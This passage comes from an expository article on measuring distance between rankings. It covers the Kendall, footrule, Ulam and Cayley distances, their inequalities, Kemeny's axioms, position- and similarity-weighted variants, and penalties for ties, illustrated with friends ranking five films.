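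U works better as a test of whether two rankings are related at all, because its values for unrelated rankings vary little. In Wellner's simulations with 100 alternatives, their standard deviation was about 1.6. A distance of 75, though still three quarters of the maximum, would be about five standard deviations below the average and very unlikely to arise by chance.

Clearly related rankings can also have an Ulam distance near the maximum. Borga and Dubach (2026), in *The longest increasing subsequences of Luce permutations and permutons*, study rankings made by drawing balls from an urn, where heavier balls are more likely to come out early. In one of their examples, the weights are n for the best item, n − 1 for the next, and so on down to 1. Someone ranking films this way would almost always put the best film above the worst, but would often confuse films of similar quality. For long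 lists, the weights imply agreement with the true order on about 69% of pairs, or a tau of about 0.39. Yet Borga and Dubach prove that the longest common subsequence with the true order grows only like √n, so U as a share of its maximum again approaches 1.

This is because a long common subsequence needs many films of similar quality to be in the right order, and the ranking of such films is close to random. Dubach (2023), in *Locally uniform random permutations with large increasing subsequences*, shows that √n growth is common, occurring whenever a continuous probability density describes how an item's place in one ranking relates to its place in the other. But if errors stay very local, as when each ball weighs half as much as the one before, the common subsequence grows in proportion to n, and U stays below a fixed share of its maximum.

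### Cayley and Hamming

The *Cayley distance*, which counts exchanges of any two alternatives, and the *Hamming distance*, which counts places that differ, both suit preferences badly. Ben agrees with Ana about the order of four films, but every film has a different place in his list. Their Hamming distance is therefore 5 and their Cayley distance is 4, both the maximum for five films. Someone whose order was the reverse of Ana's would be closer to her than Ben is by both measures. The Hamming distance would be 4, because the middle film keeps its place, and the Cayley distance would be 2, because exchanging a with e and b with d is enough. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* gives another example, in which two people's orders of five items differ only by an exchange of the first and last. The Cayley distance is a quarter of its maximum, while the Kendall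 distance is 70% of its maximum. It might be reasonable to treat the two orders as close if they were positions on a genome, but not if they were preferences.

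## Do the measures agree with one another, and when is a distance large?

Unlike the Ulam distance, the footrule always stays within a fixed factor of the Kendall distance. For any two rankings,

K ≤ F ≤ 2K

Diaconis and Graham proved this inequality in 1977. If the footrule distance between two people is 8, they disagree about at least four and at most eight pairs of films.

### Why the footrule stays between K and 2K

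The upper bound holds because K swaps of neighbouring films turn Ana's list into Ben's. Each swap moves two films by one place, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule distance from Ana's list, and K swaps add at most 2K.

Some swaps increase K but not F. Reversing a b c takes three swaps. The first two move a to the bottom, giving b c a and a footrule distance F of 4. The third exchanges b and c, which moves c further from its original place but returns b to second place, so F stays at 4 while K rises to 3. Hadjicostas and Monico explain that F equals 2K exactly when no three films appear in fully reversed order.

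The lower bound is harder to prove, and *Notes on the combinatorial fundamentals of algebra* (2020) calls it "tricky". *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (Dasdan, 2018) follows the original proof in sorting the discordant pairs into two types. If Ana ranks film x above film y and Ben ranks y above x, the pair's type depends on how Ben's place for x compares with Ana's place for y.

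- If Ben has x at that place or lower, then x fell to or past the place where Ana has y. Charge the pair to x. Each such pair uses up a different place that x fell through, so x gets at most one charge for each place it fell.
- If Ben has x higher than that, then y rose past the place where Ben has x. Charge the pair to y, which gets at most one charge for each place it rose.

Each discordant pair counts against a film, and no film has more pairs counted against it than the number of places it moved, so K is at most F. Between Ana's and Ben's orders, all four discordant pairs count against film a, which fell four places.

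Diaconis and Graham also proved a sharper lower bound, K + T ≤ F, where T is the Cayley distance, the smallest number of exchanges of any two films. Hadjicostas and Monico call the original proof long and not intuitive. They also found a recursion, which Archer, Geary and Laudone (2024), in *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations*, use as their main tool, and it suggests a shorter argument. Take the film that Ana puts last, at place n, and suppose Ben has it at place j. Exchange it with the film at the bottom of Ben's list, which Ana has at place m. Let g be n minus the larger of j and m. Then:

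- F falls by exactly 2g.
- K falls by at most 2g − 1. The exchange settles the pair itself, plus two more pairs for each film that stands between the two in both lists. At most g − 1 films can do so.
- T falls by at most 1, because this is a single exchange.

So K + T never falls by more than F does. Repeating the step with Ana's second-last film, and so on up her list, makes the lists identical and brings all three distances to zero, so K + T can't have started out larger than F.

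| Compared with Ana | K | T | K + T | F | 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (b c d e a) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cleo (b a d c e) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| d e c a b | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Full reversal (e d c b a) | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

For Ben and Cleo the two bounds are equal, so K and T alone determine the footrule. The full reversal meets only the lower bound, and d e c a b meets neither. Of the 120 possible rankings of five films, 42 meet the upper bound, 103 meet the sharper lower bound and 34 meet both. Archer and colleagues show that, for any number of films, the number of rankings that meet both bounds is a Fibonacci number.

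### Tau and rho can differ widely

A similar inequality, due to Henry Daniels, links the two correlation coefficients. For long lists it reads

−1 ≤ 3τ − 2ρ ≤ 1

where τ is Kendall's tau and ρ is Spearman's rho. It comes from counting triples of films. Σd² is twice the sum, over all discordant pairs, of how many places apart the two films are in Ana's list. A pair that is s places apart has s − 1 films in between. Half of Σd² is therefore K plus the number of triples whose top and bottom films are in reversed order in the other list, and these are exactly the triples with two or three discordant pairs. Since each discordant pair belongs to n − 2 triples, it follows that

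nK − Σd² = the number of triples with one or three discordant pairs

For Ben this is 20 − 20 = 0, for Cleo 10 − 4 = 6, and for the full reversal 50 − 40 = 10, which is all the triples. The right-hand side can't be negative or exceed the total number of triples, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. In terms of the coefficients, 3nτ − 2(n + 1)ρ therefore lies between −(n − 2) and n − 2, and dividing by n gives Daniels's inequality for long lists. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau in Normal and Contaminated Normal* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives a version for short lists with 3(n + 2) in place of 3n, but two identical rankings would violate it.

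With a tau of 0.2 in a long list, the inequality allows any rho from −0.2 to 0.8. James Durbin and Alan Stuart lowered the upper limit to 0.68 in 1951. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig first derived the exact limits in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (2015), and by their formula the largest possible rho is about 0.66. The lower limit of −0.2 was already exact.

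Tau and rho can even have opposite signs. Suppose Ana ranks seven films a b c d e f g, and a friend ranks them c d e f g a b, with Ana's top two at the bottom. They agree on 11 of the 21 pairs, so tau is just above zero, at 0.05. But rho squares each film's difference in rank, so the five-place differences for a and b count heavily, and rho is −0.25.

Tau is also usually closer to zero than rho for the same data. Xu and colleagues give the average of each coefficient for rankings of two normally distributed quantities. If the ordinary correlation between those quantities is 0.5, tau averages about 0.33 and rho about 0.48 for long lists. A rho of 0.48 between two people therefore doesn't show that they are more alike than two others with a tau of 0.33.

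### Opposite verdicts on who is closer

A factor of two is enough to change who counts as closer. In the Milwaukee example, Xaviera's footrule distance from both Yvette and Zelda is the maximum, but she orders 2/3 of the pairs differently from Yvette and all of them differently from Zelda. The square root of Σd² also separates them, at 0.87 of its maximum for Yvette and its full maximum for Zelda.

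Ha and Haddawy call two distances "relatively equivalent" if they always agree on which of two people is closer to a third. No two of these three distances are relatively equivalent, and Ha and Haddawy leave open which one a recommender system should use.

With four films, the Kendall distance and the footrule can contradict each other outright. Compare a b c d with these two rankings:

- c d a b has K = 4 and F = 8.
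- d b c a has K = 5 and F = 6.

The Kendall distance and the footrule can disagree about which of two rankings is closer to an original. If one ranking moves every film two places and another only swaps the top and bottom films, the first is closer by the Kendall distance and the second by the footrule. The swap moves only two films, but it reverses the order of each relative to every film between them.

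If one person's Kendall distance from Ana is at least twice another's, the first person's footrule distance from her is also larger. Ben's Kendall distance of 4 is exactly twice Cleo's, so Cleo must also be closer to Ana by the footrule.

### What unrelated rankings look like

Whether a distance is large depends on what you compare it with. One benchmark is the distance between two unrelated rankings, for example when one of them is a random shuffle of the film titles.

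Each pair then has an even chance of being discordant, so the average Kendall distance is n(n − 1)/4. To find the variance, we can build the shuffled list by inserting the films one at a time in Ana's order. The i-th film is equally likely to land above any number of the films already there, from 0 to i − 1, and it forms a discordant pair with each film it lands above. These numbers are independent, so the variance of the distance is the sum of their variances, n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72.

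Two places picked at random from 1 to n are (n² − 1)/(3n) apart on average, so the average footrule distance between two random orders of n films is (n² − 1)/3. Diaconis and Graham found that the variance is (n + 1)(2n² + 7)/45.

| Five films | Average for unrelated rankings | Standard deviation | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 2.0 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 8 | 2.8 | 8 | 4 |

Ben's ranking is exactly as far from Ana's as a shuffled list would be on average when measured by the footrule, and slightly closer when measured by the Kendall distance. Cleo's ranking is about one and a half standard deviations closer to Ana's than average by both measures.

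The two distances usually rise and fall together. Ekhad and Zeilberger calculated that for shuffled lists the correlation between K and F is already 0.92 for five films and approaches 3/√10, or about 0.95, as the lists get longer. Tau and rho are even more closely correlated. The covariance that Xu and colleagues derive implies a correlation of 0.98 for five films, approaching 1 for long lists. Contradictions like the one with four films are therefore possible, but most likely between people who are at similar distances.

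### The maximum and chance answer different questions

Dividing the distance between two people's rankings by the largest possible distance shows how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. To judge whether chance could explain their agreement, we can compare their distance with the distances between randomly shuffled lists.

The same share of the maximum can mean different things for different measures. Dasdan computed the Kendall distance and the footrule for all 3.6 million rankings of ten items. The median was 0.50 of the maximum for the Kendall distance and 0.66 for the footrule. A value of 0.6 is therefore larger than usual for the Kendall distance but smaller than usual for the footrule. Similarly, Ana and Ben's footrule score of −1/3 on the scale from 1 to −1 is the average for unrelated rankings of five films, so it does not indicate mild disagreement.

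*Group Representations in Probability and Statistics* (Diaconis, 1988), which contains *Metrics on Groups*, illustrates the difference with the US draft lottery, which gave every birth date a number. Ordered by average number, highest first, the months are March, May, April, February, January, June, October, July, August, September, November, December. A fair lottery would have no tendency to follow the calendar. The footrule distance from calendar order is 18. The maximum is 72, but Diaconis says that knowing this "doesn't help much". For months in random order, the average distance is 47.7 and the standard deviation is 9.2. The probability of a distance of 18 or less is about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the lottery was not properly random.

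The lottery's Kendall distance K is also low, at 11 against an average of 33. But its Cayley distance T is 7, close to the average of 8.9, and shows nothing unusual. A pattern that is clear in one measure can be missed by another, even when the three distances are exactly related, as they are here (K + T = 11 + 7 = 18 = F).

In a group of three or more, the average distance between people can't reach the maximum. Three people can't all disagree about the same pair of films, because at least two of them must order it the same way. So their three Kendall distances can't average more than two thirds of the maximum. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) constructs examples in which all three distances equal this limit. In a large group the limit on the average is close to one half, so an average near 0.5 would mean the group is about as divided as it could be.

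### Why short lists show little

Cleo's apparent closeness to Ana could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible rankings, 14 have a Kendall distance of 2 or less from Ana's, so a shuffled list would be at least as close 12% of the time, or 14% by the footrule. With five films, two rankings can differ by at most one swap of neighbours if the probability of such a close match by chance is to be below the customary 5%. With three films, even identical rankings happen by chance one time in six.

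The same tau is much stronger evidence that two rankings are related when the lists are longer. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of tau is 0.41 with five films and 0.07 with 100. Ben's tau of 0.2 is half a standard deviation above zero, whereas the same value for two rankings of 100 films would be almost three standard deviations above zero.

Exact probabilities are best for short lists. In *Tables of the Distribution of Spearman's Footrule*, Ury and Kleinecke (1979) give them for up to ten items, with approximate values for 11 to 15, and consider the normal curve adequate for longer lists. Ekhad and Zeilberger have since used a method from *The generating function for total displacement* (2014) to compute the exact distribution quickly for up to 50 items.

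Two people's tastes may be related even if their rankings are no closer than chance could easily explain. Ana and Ben agree completely about four of the five films, but five films are too few to tell this apart from luck. Even a distance too small to attribute to chance may not mean much. If nearly everyone prefers the same few popular films, most pairs of people will be closer than two shuffled lists. To find out whether Ana and Cleo are unusually alike, we would have to compare their distance with the distances between other people who ranked the same films.

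### A shortcut to a group's ranking

The inequality K ≤ F ≤ 2K has a practical use in combining rankings. The *Kendall consensus*, also called the Kemeny ranking, is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the voters' rankings. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. According to *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026), the problem is easy for one or two voters and NP-hard for any larger fixed number. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* study the smallest hard case, three voters. These results concern the worst cases, and *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) reports exact solutions for some problems with up to a thousand candidates.

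Minimizing the total footrule is much easier. The cost of putting a film in, say, third place depends only on where the voters have that film, not on where the other films go. The task is then to match films to places at the lowest total cost, which standard algorithms do quickly. *How to aggregate Top-lists* (2018), which extends the method to lists of people's top few choices, credits it to Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*. The resulting ranking has at most twice the smallest possible total Kendall distance, because

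total K of the footrule consensus ≤ its total F ≤ total F of the Kendall consensus ≤ 2 × total K of the Kendall consensus

The middle step holds because no ranking has a smaller total footrule than the footrule consensus. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the Kendall consensus is b a c d e, with a total Kendall distance of 5. That ranking and Cleo's own list, b a d c e, tie for the smallest total footrule. If the algorithm returns Cleo's list, the total Kendall distance is 6, below the guaranteed limit of 10.

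## Why count swaps, and should every swap count the same?

The Kendall consensus and the footrule consensus can be different rankings, so a group that wants one ranking needs a reason to prefer one distance to the other. In 1959, Kemeny offered a reason by listing conditions that a distance between preferences should meet and stating that only one distance meets them all. According to Can and Storcken's *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (2013), the proof appeared three years later in a book by Kemeny and Snell.

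### Kemeny's axioms

1. *Metric.* The distance meets the three conditions for a metric.
2. *Additivity.* If ranking y lies between x and z, then d(x, z) = d(x, y) + d(y, z).
3. *Relabelling.* Renaming the alternatives in the same way in both rankings doesn't change the distance.
4. *Segment.* If two rankings agree at the top and at the bottom and differ only in a segment in the middle, their distance is the same as if people had ranked only the alternatives in that segment.
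5. *Unit.* The smallest positive distance is 1.

Additivity depends on what "between" means. For Kemeny, a ranking lies between two others if it orders every pair of alternatives the way at least one of them does. The ranking b c a d e lies between Ana's and Ben's because it orders a against b and c as Ben does, orders a against d and e as Ana does, and agrees with both on the other pairs. Its Kendall distance from each is 2, and these add up to the distance of 4 between Ana's and Ben's rankings. Cleo's ranking is not between theirs, because she puts d above c and neither of them does. The route through her ranking has length 2 + 4 = 6.

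The axiom can be read in terms of changes of mind. If Ana changes her mind about two pairs this year and two more next year, without undoing any of the earlier changes, she has moved as far as someone who changed their mind about all four at once.

The unit axiom is only a convention, because doubling every distance doesn't change which of two distances is larger. Kemeny allowed ties, so his smallest step turns a preference for a over b into indifference between them. A full swap takes two such steps, so his distance is 2K for rankings without ties.

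### Why only pair counting meets them

Can and Storcken's short proof for rankings without ties starts with the weight of swapping two neighbours. By the relabelling axiom, swapping the films in first and second place has the same weight whichever films they are. This weight is c₁, and the weight of swapping the films in second and third place is c₂.

Now take three films in the order x y z and reverse them. There are two ways to do it with three swaps:

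- x y z → y x z → y z x → z y x costs c₁ + c₂ + c₁.
- x y z → x z y → z x y → z y x costs c₂ + c₁ + c₂.

Every ranking on both routes lies between x y z and z y x, so by additivity each total equals the distance between those two rankings. The totals are therefore equal, which gives c₁ = c₂. The same argument applies further down a longer list, so all swaps of neighbours count the same.

Bubble sort turns Ben's list into Ana's with K swaps and never reverses a pair on which they agree, so every list along the way lies between theirs. By additivity, the distance between their lists is K times the distance produced by one swap, which the unit axiom fixes.

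The footrule and the Ulam distance violate additivity. The footrule distance from a b c to c b a is 4, but the distances through b a c, which lies between them, add up to 2 + 4 = 6. The Ulam distance from a b c to b c a is 1, but the distances through b a c add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who counts a misplaced film as one disagreement, however far it has moved, will reject additivity and has no reason to accept Kemeny's conclusion.

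### An axiom too many

This proof does not use the segment axiom. Farnoud and colleagues pointed this out for rankings without ties in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*. They conjectured that the axiom is also redundant when people may tie alternatives, which Can and Storcken proved. The redundancy may have gone unnoticed because Kemeny and Snell used the axiom in almost every lemma of their proof.

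None of the other four axioms is redundant, because for each one Can and Storcken give a function that violates it and satisfies the rest. Counting a pair twice whenever it contains film a violates only relabelling. Setting the distance between any two different rankings to 1 violates only additivity. Doubling Kemeny's distance violates only the unit axiom. To violate only the metric conditions, they make the distance between two orders of a single pair depend on which order comes first.

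### Does the Frobenius distance also meet the axioms?

Dezert, Shekhovtsov and Sałabun (2024) say in *A new distance between rankings* that Kemeny was wrong to think only his distance meets his axioms, because a distance based on the Frobenius norm, a standard way to measure the size of a table of numbers, meets them too. Each person has a table with a row and a column for every film. An entry is 1 if the person prefers the row's film to the column's, −1 if they prefer the column's, and 0 if they tie the two. The Frobenius distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two people's tables.

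For rankings without ties, each discordant pair produces one difference of 2 and one of −2, and all other differences are 0. The squares add up to 8K, so the distance is √(8K). It is about 5.7 between Ana and Ben and exactly 4 between Ana and Cleo. Since √(8K) rises with K, this distance always puts pairs of people in the same order of closeness as Kendall's.

But the Frobenius distance is not additive. The ranking b c a d e is at distance 4 from Ana's ranking and 4 from Ben's, which adds up to more than the distance of 5.7 between Ana's and Ben's rankings.

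Dezert and colleagues state Kemeny's axiom in full, including the condition that the two sides of the triangle inequality are equal exactly when the middle ranking lies between the others. They list cases in which their own distance breaks this condition, and they consider its behaviour more reasonable than that of Kemeny's distance. But when they check their distance against the axioms, they take this one to require only a true metric, on the grounds that Kemeny had to choose a notion of betweenness. Under that weaker reading, Kemeny's distance is no longer the only one that satisfies the axioms, but the axioms hardly restrict anything, since even a distance of 1 between any two different rankings would pass.

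Defining "between" as lying on a straight line between the two tables would not rescue the claim. The Frobenius distance would then be additive, but no ranking without ties would lie between two others, so the axiom would be empty for such rankings. Kemeny's result therefore stands, although *Distances Between Partial Preference Orderings* (2024) repeats the same authors' claim to have refuted it.

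Their other argument concerns the rankings D B A C and B C D A, which disagree on three of six pairs. Kendall's distance between them is 0.5 of its maximum, and the Frobenius distance is 0.71 of its maximum. Dezert and colleagues find the higher figure more sensible, since B is just above A in one ranking and three places above it in the other. But the Frobenius distance doesn't depend on such gaps, because any two rankings of four items that disagree on three pairs score 0.71.

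The square root does matter when choosing a group's ranking, because it changes the totals. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the Kendall consensus b a c d e has a total Frobenius distance of about 10.6. Ana's and Cleo's own lists each have a total of about 9.7, the lowest possible. With square roots, a few large disagreements add less to the total than many small ones, which favours a list that matches one person exactly.

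### First place and last place

A more serious objection to the Kendall distance is that it counts swapping a person's two favourites the same as swapping their two least favourites. Farnoud and colleagues illustrate this with the Economist Intelligence Unit's ranking of the ten best cities to live in, which began with Melbourne, Vienna, Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna gives a Kendall distance of 1, and so does swapping Toronto and Calgary, but readers notice the first swap at once and may have to search for the second.

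Web search data illustrate the objection to counting every swap the same. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) uses Yahoo data in which the click-through rate was 0.488 for the top result, 0.146 for the second, and 0.027 for both the ninth and the tenth. Swapping the top two results therefore redirects far more traffic than swapping the ninth and tenth, which redirects almost none.

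To let the position of a disagreement matter, one has to weaken additivity. Dropping the segment axiom, which explicitly makes position irrelevant, is not enough, because the other axioms already imply it.

### Weighting by position

Suppose that swapping the films in places i and i + 1 costs wᵢ. Reversing x y z then costs 2.5 by one route and 2 by the other if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = ½, so the two routes can't both measure the distance. Farnoud and colleagues let the cheaper one do so:

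d(x, y) = min Σ wᵢ

The sum covers all the swaps in a sequence that turns x into y, and the minimum is over all such sequences. If every wᵢ is 1, this is the Kendall distance.

Farnoud and colleagues also show which axioms lead to this formula. Kemeny's additivity applies to every ranking between two others. They require only that, when two people disagree about more than one pair, additivity holds for at least one ranking between theirs. They also allow some swaps to add nothing to the distance, and they drop the segment and unit axioms. The distances that satisfy these weaker axioms are exactly those given by the formula. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) developed the approach further in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*. In economics, Can (2014), in *Weighted distances between preferences*, studied a related class of weighted measures and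 found that only the one that minimizes over paths is a metric that generalizes Kemeny's.

Swapping first and second place, then third and fourth, turns Ana's list into Cleo's, so the distance between the lists is w₁ + w₃. Farnoud and colleagues use weights that fall by 10% with each place, which gives 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the weights halve with each place, it is 1 + ¼ = 1.25. The table shows all three pairs of friends.

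| | All swaps cost 1 | Cost falls by 10% per place | Cost halves with each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 4 | 3.44 | 1.88 |
| Ana and Cleo | 2 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Ben and Cleo | 4 | 3.25 | 1.13 |

When each swap counts half as much as the one above it, Cleo is closer to Ben than to Ana. She disagrees with Ben on twice as many pairs, but she shares a favourite film with him and not with Ana. Cleo stays closer to Ben as long as each swap counts less than about 54% as much as the one above it; above that threshold, she is closer to Ana.

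Farnoud and colleagues note that top-heavy weights also let a candidate finish high in a group ranking despite a few very bad placings, much as some juries discard outlying scores. Weights can instead be high at both ends. In a ranking of a hundred cities, for example, readers may care about the ten best and the ten worst and ignore the middle.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii handle positions differently. They give each film the average cost of the places it crosses between the two lists, and weight each discordant pair by the product of its two films' averages. The result is easy to compute, but it isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which they say it satisfies. With costs of 1 and ½, taken from one of their examples, the distance from x y z to z y x is about 2.06 directly, but only 1.125 + 0.25, or about 1.38, through z x y. In their proof, they treat the films' averages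 as fixed weights, but the averages change with the two rankings being compared.

### Weighting by what changes places

How much a swap counts can also depend on how similar the two alternatives are. Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, as Farnoud and colleagues point out, while Melbourne and Vienna are on different continents, so swapping Toronto and Calgary might count for less. Kumar and Vassilvitskii argue that in web search, swapping two near-duplicate pages should add little to the distance, even at the top of the list.

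They therefore give every pair of alternatives i and j a dissimilarity D(i, j) and add up the dissimilarities of the discordant pairs. Suppose films a and b are from the same series and have a dissimilarity of 0.2, while c is a comedy, d is a horror film, and their dissimilarity is 1. The distance between Ana and Cleo is then 1.2 instead of 2. Most of it comes from their disagreement about c and d, even though these films are lower on their lists.

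Weights of this kind keep additivity, because each pair still has a fixed weight. They give up invariance under relabelling instead, since exchanging the names of b and c would change the result. *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance* (2024) shows that a pair-weighted distance is a metric exactly when every weight is positive. If the weight of a and b were 0, two people who disagreed only about the order of those films would be at distance 0.

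A film can also have its own weight, for example because it matters more to the people choosing. Kumar and Vassilvitskii count each discordant pair as the product of the two films' weights. If a, b and c have weights 1, 2 and 3, the distance between a b c and b c a is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5.

### What remains of the footrule inequality

The inequality of Diaconis and Graham also holds unchanged when films have weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii define a weighted footrule that measures how far a film has moved by the total weight of the films it has passed, rather than their number, and multiplies this by the film's own weight. In the example with weights 1, 2 and 3, the weighted footrule is 10, twice the weighted Kendall distance.

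Their proof replaces a film of weight 3 with three copies that always stay next to each other in the ranking. A discordant pair with weights 2 and 3 then becomes six discordant pairs of copies. This turns the weighted distances into ordinary distances between longer lists, so the weighted footrule is again at least the weighted Kendall distance and at most twice it. The same bounds hold for their position weights, because the two rankings determine the averages. For the distance based on the lowest-weight route, *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (2012) provides a matching footrule and extends the inequality to these two distances.

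The result is weaker with dissimilarities. If the dissimilarities satisfy the triangle inequality, each of the two distances is at most three times the other. Kumar and Vassilvitskii conjectured that the footrule is still never smaller than the Kendall distance, but could not prove it.

The weighted Kendall distance and the weighted footrule agree rather well in practice. Kumar and Vassilvitskii ranked the top ten results of about 80,000 Yahoo queries by clicks and compared these rankings with the search engine's own. The correlation between the two distances was 0.96 without weights and 0.98 with weights that favour the top. The choice between them therefore matters a little less with these weights, but the agreement between the distances is not evidence that the weights are right.

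### Does distance have to be the same in both directions?

The weights so far are the same for both people. Rast's *Perspectival Disagreement* considers cases where they might differ. John's order of preference for dinner is salad, goulash, pizza, steak, and Mary's is the reverse. If only pizza and steak are left, the choice matters a lot to Mary, because they are her two favourites, but little to John, who dislikes both.

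Rast builds this into the footrule by multiplying each alternative's displacement by a weight that depends on its place in one person's list. With five films, the weights are 5 for the person's favourite, then 4, 3, 2 and 1.

From Ana's perspective, Ben is at distance 30. Her favourite, film a, is four places lower in his ranking, which alone contributes 4 × 5 = 20. From Ben's perspective, Ana is only at distance 18, because film a is at the bottom of his ranking and contributes 4 × 1 = 4. Ana ranks every other film one place lower than he does. Ben may reasonably feel that Ana nearly shares his taste, while she feels that he has ranked the best film last.

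A distance that depends on direction isn't a metric. Rast doesn't see this as a defect, and making the measure symmetric again would defeat its purpose. But losing symmetry causes practical problems, since methods for grouping people by taste generally assume a single distance for each pair.

Some apparent asymmetries do not require an asymmetric measure. John can be Mary's nearest neighbour without Mary being his, because someone else is nearer to him. Under the ordinary footrule, Ben is closer to Cleo than to Ana, but Cleo is closer to Ana than to Ben. Rast's opening example with three people also gives each pair the same distance in both directions. It shows that disagreements near the top can count for more, which symmetric weights can also express.

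### What the rankings leave open

A ranking records that Ana prefers a to b and b to c, but not whether the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between b and c. Any weighting of swaps by position therefore relies on an assumption about these gaps. Rast gives a case in which the usual assumption, that swaps near the top matter more, looks wrong. Politicians rank four responses to a country that is building nuclear weapons in breach of a treaty: sanctions, diplomatic pressure, a threat of military intervention, and air strikes without warning. Two politicians who rank the military options last may care more about the order of those two than about the order of the first two, because more lives depend on it.

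Measuring how strongly each person feels would help only if strength of feeling can be compared between people, which philosophers and economists have disputed for decades. Rast concludes that perspective-dependent distances can be used to model particular cases but don't undermine ordinary distances.

Equal weights are also a choice, since they follow from an additivity axiom that one may reject. Their advantage is that they require only the rankings. Other weights are easier to defend when they come from evidence outside the rankings, such as click-through rates, the stakes of a decision, or the sets of alternatives people will have to choose from. Without such evidence, it helps to compute the distance under several weightings. Ana is closer to Cleo than to Ben under all three weightings in the table, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Whether Cleo is closer to Ana or to Ben depends on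 how much more the top of the list matters.

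## How should ties and unranked alternatives be counted?

So far, everyone has ranked all five films. Two more friends have also seen them all, but Dan puts film a first and leaves the other four places empty, and Eva hands in a blank form. How far is each of them from Ana, who ranked the films a b c d e?

Ties and unranked alternatives are common. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, mention people who order only their top few items, and hotels rated in whole numbers from 0 to 5, many of which get the same score. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* points out that sorting a database by a field with few distinct values also produces many ties.

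Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting*, treat the candidates a voter leaves off a ballot as tied below those on it. Under this convention, Dan ranks a above a tie among b, c, d and e, and Eva ties all five films. This is an assumption, since Dan may have preferences among those four films that he didn't write down.

### Why the usual formulas disagree

Without ties, three methods give the same Kendall distance: counting the pairs in opposite order, subtracting the number of pairs in the same order from the total, and counting the fewest swaps of neighbours that turn one list into the other. With ties, the results differ. Ana and Dan put no pair in opposite order, so the first method gives 0. They put only four of the ten pairs in the same order, so the second gives 6. The third gives no distance from Dan's list to Ana's, because swaps can't break Dan's ties.

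The footrule needs a place for every film, and Dan has given only one.

### A charge for each tie

In 2006 Ronald Fagin and four co-authors added a *penalty parameter* p, between 0 and 1, to the Kendall distance. Each pair of alternatives then counts as follows:

- 0 if both people put the pair in the same order, or if both tie it
- 1 if they put it in opposite order
- p if one person orders the pair and the other ties it

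With D for the number of discordant pairs and T for the number of pairs that exactly one person ties, the distance is

K(p) = D + pT

Ana orders six pairs that Dan ties, and Ana and Dan contradict each other on no pair, so the distance between them is 6p. Cleo's distance from Ana is 2, and Ben's is 4. Dan is therefore closer to Ana than Cleo is if p is below 1/3, and farther from her than Ben is if p is above 2/3.

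Computing K(p) takes no longer than computing the ordinary Kendall distance. Bansal and Fernández-Baca adapt merge sort so that it never splits a group of tied items, which makes it faster when there are few groups. Hotels rated from 0 to 5 form at most six groups, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of hotels.

### Why p should be at least one half

Suppose three people rank two films, a and b. The first puts a ahead of b, the second puts b ahead of a, and the third ties them. The first two rankings are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance p from the tie. Going from the first ranking to the second through the tie covers a distance of 2p. The triangle inequality requires 1 ≤ 2p, so p must be at least 1/2.

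That is also enough for longer lists, because if the triangle inequality holds for every pair of films, it holds for the sum over all pairs. The inequality sets no upper limit on p, but if p were above 1, a tie would count as a bigger disagreement than the opposite preference.

Cicirello notes that K(p) is a near metric for p between 0 and 1/2. The direct distance between two rankings is at most 1/(2p) times the total distance through a third, or five times when p = 0.1.

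At p = 0 there is no limit. Eva is at distance 0 from everyone, including Ana and Ben, who disagree with each other about four pairs. A search for the person whose taste is closest to Ana's would return Eva, who has expressed no preferences. The first condition for a metric also fails, because different rankings can be at distance 0.

These arguments allow any p from 1/2 to 1, but Kemeny's additivity axiom allows only 1/2. A tie between a and b lies between the orders a b and b a, so its distances to the two orders must add up to the distance between them, which gives 2p = 1. *Bayesian inference of a new Mallows model for characterising symptom sequences* (2023), which models the order in which symptoms of a disease appear, reaches the same value less formally. It follows Fagin and his co-authors in calling 1/2 a "neutral" penalty, halfway between the penalties for agreement and contradiction.

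Someone who rejects additivity can still defend a higher value. If Ana asks Dan to pick the second film of the evening and he has no preference, that may be nearly as unhelpful to her as a wrong preference.

### Someone who ranks nothing

At p = 1/2, Eva's blank form is at the same distance from every ranking without ties. She ties all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each adds 1/2, so the distance is n(n − 1)/4, or 5 for five films. This is also the average Kendall distance between two unrelated rankings.

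The two numbers match because a tie adds as much to the distance as a coin toss would on average. If Eva ordered each pair at random, she would contradict Ana half of the time. Duchin and Tapp prove more generally that K(1/2) is the average number of discordant pairs when the same random order breaks the ties in both people's rankings.

So Ben, at distance 4, is closer to Ana than Eva is. He agrees with Ana on six of the ten pairs, whereas Eva has shown no agreement with her on any of them.

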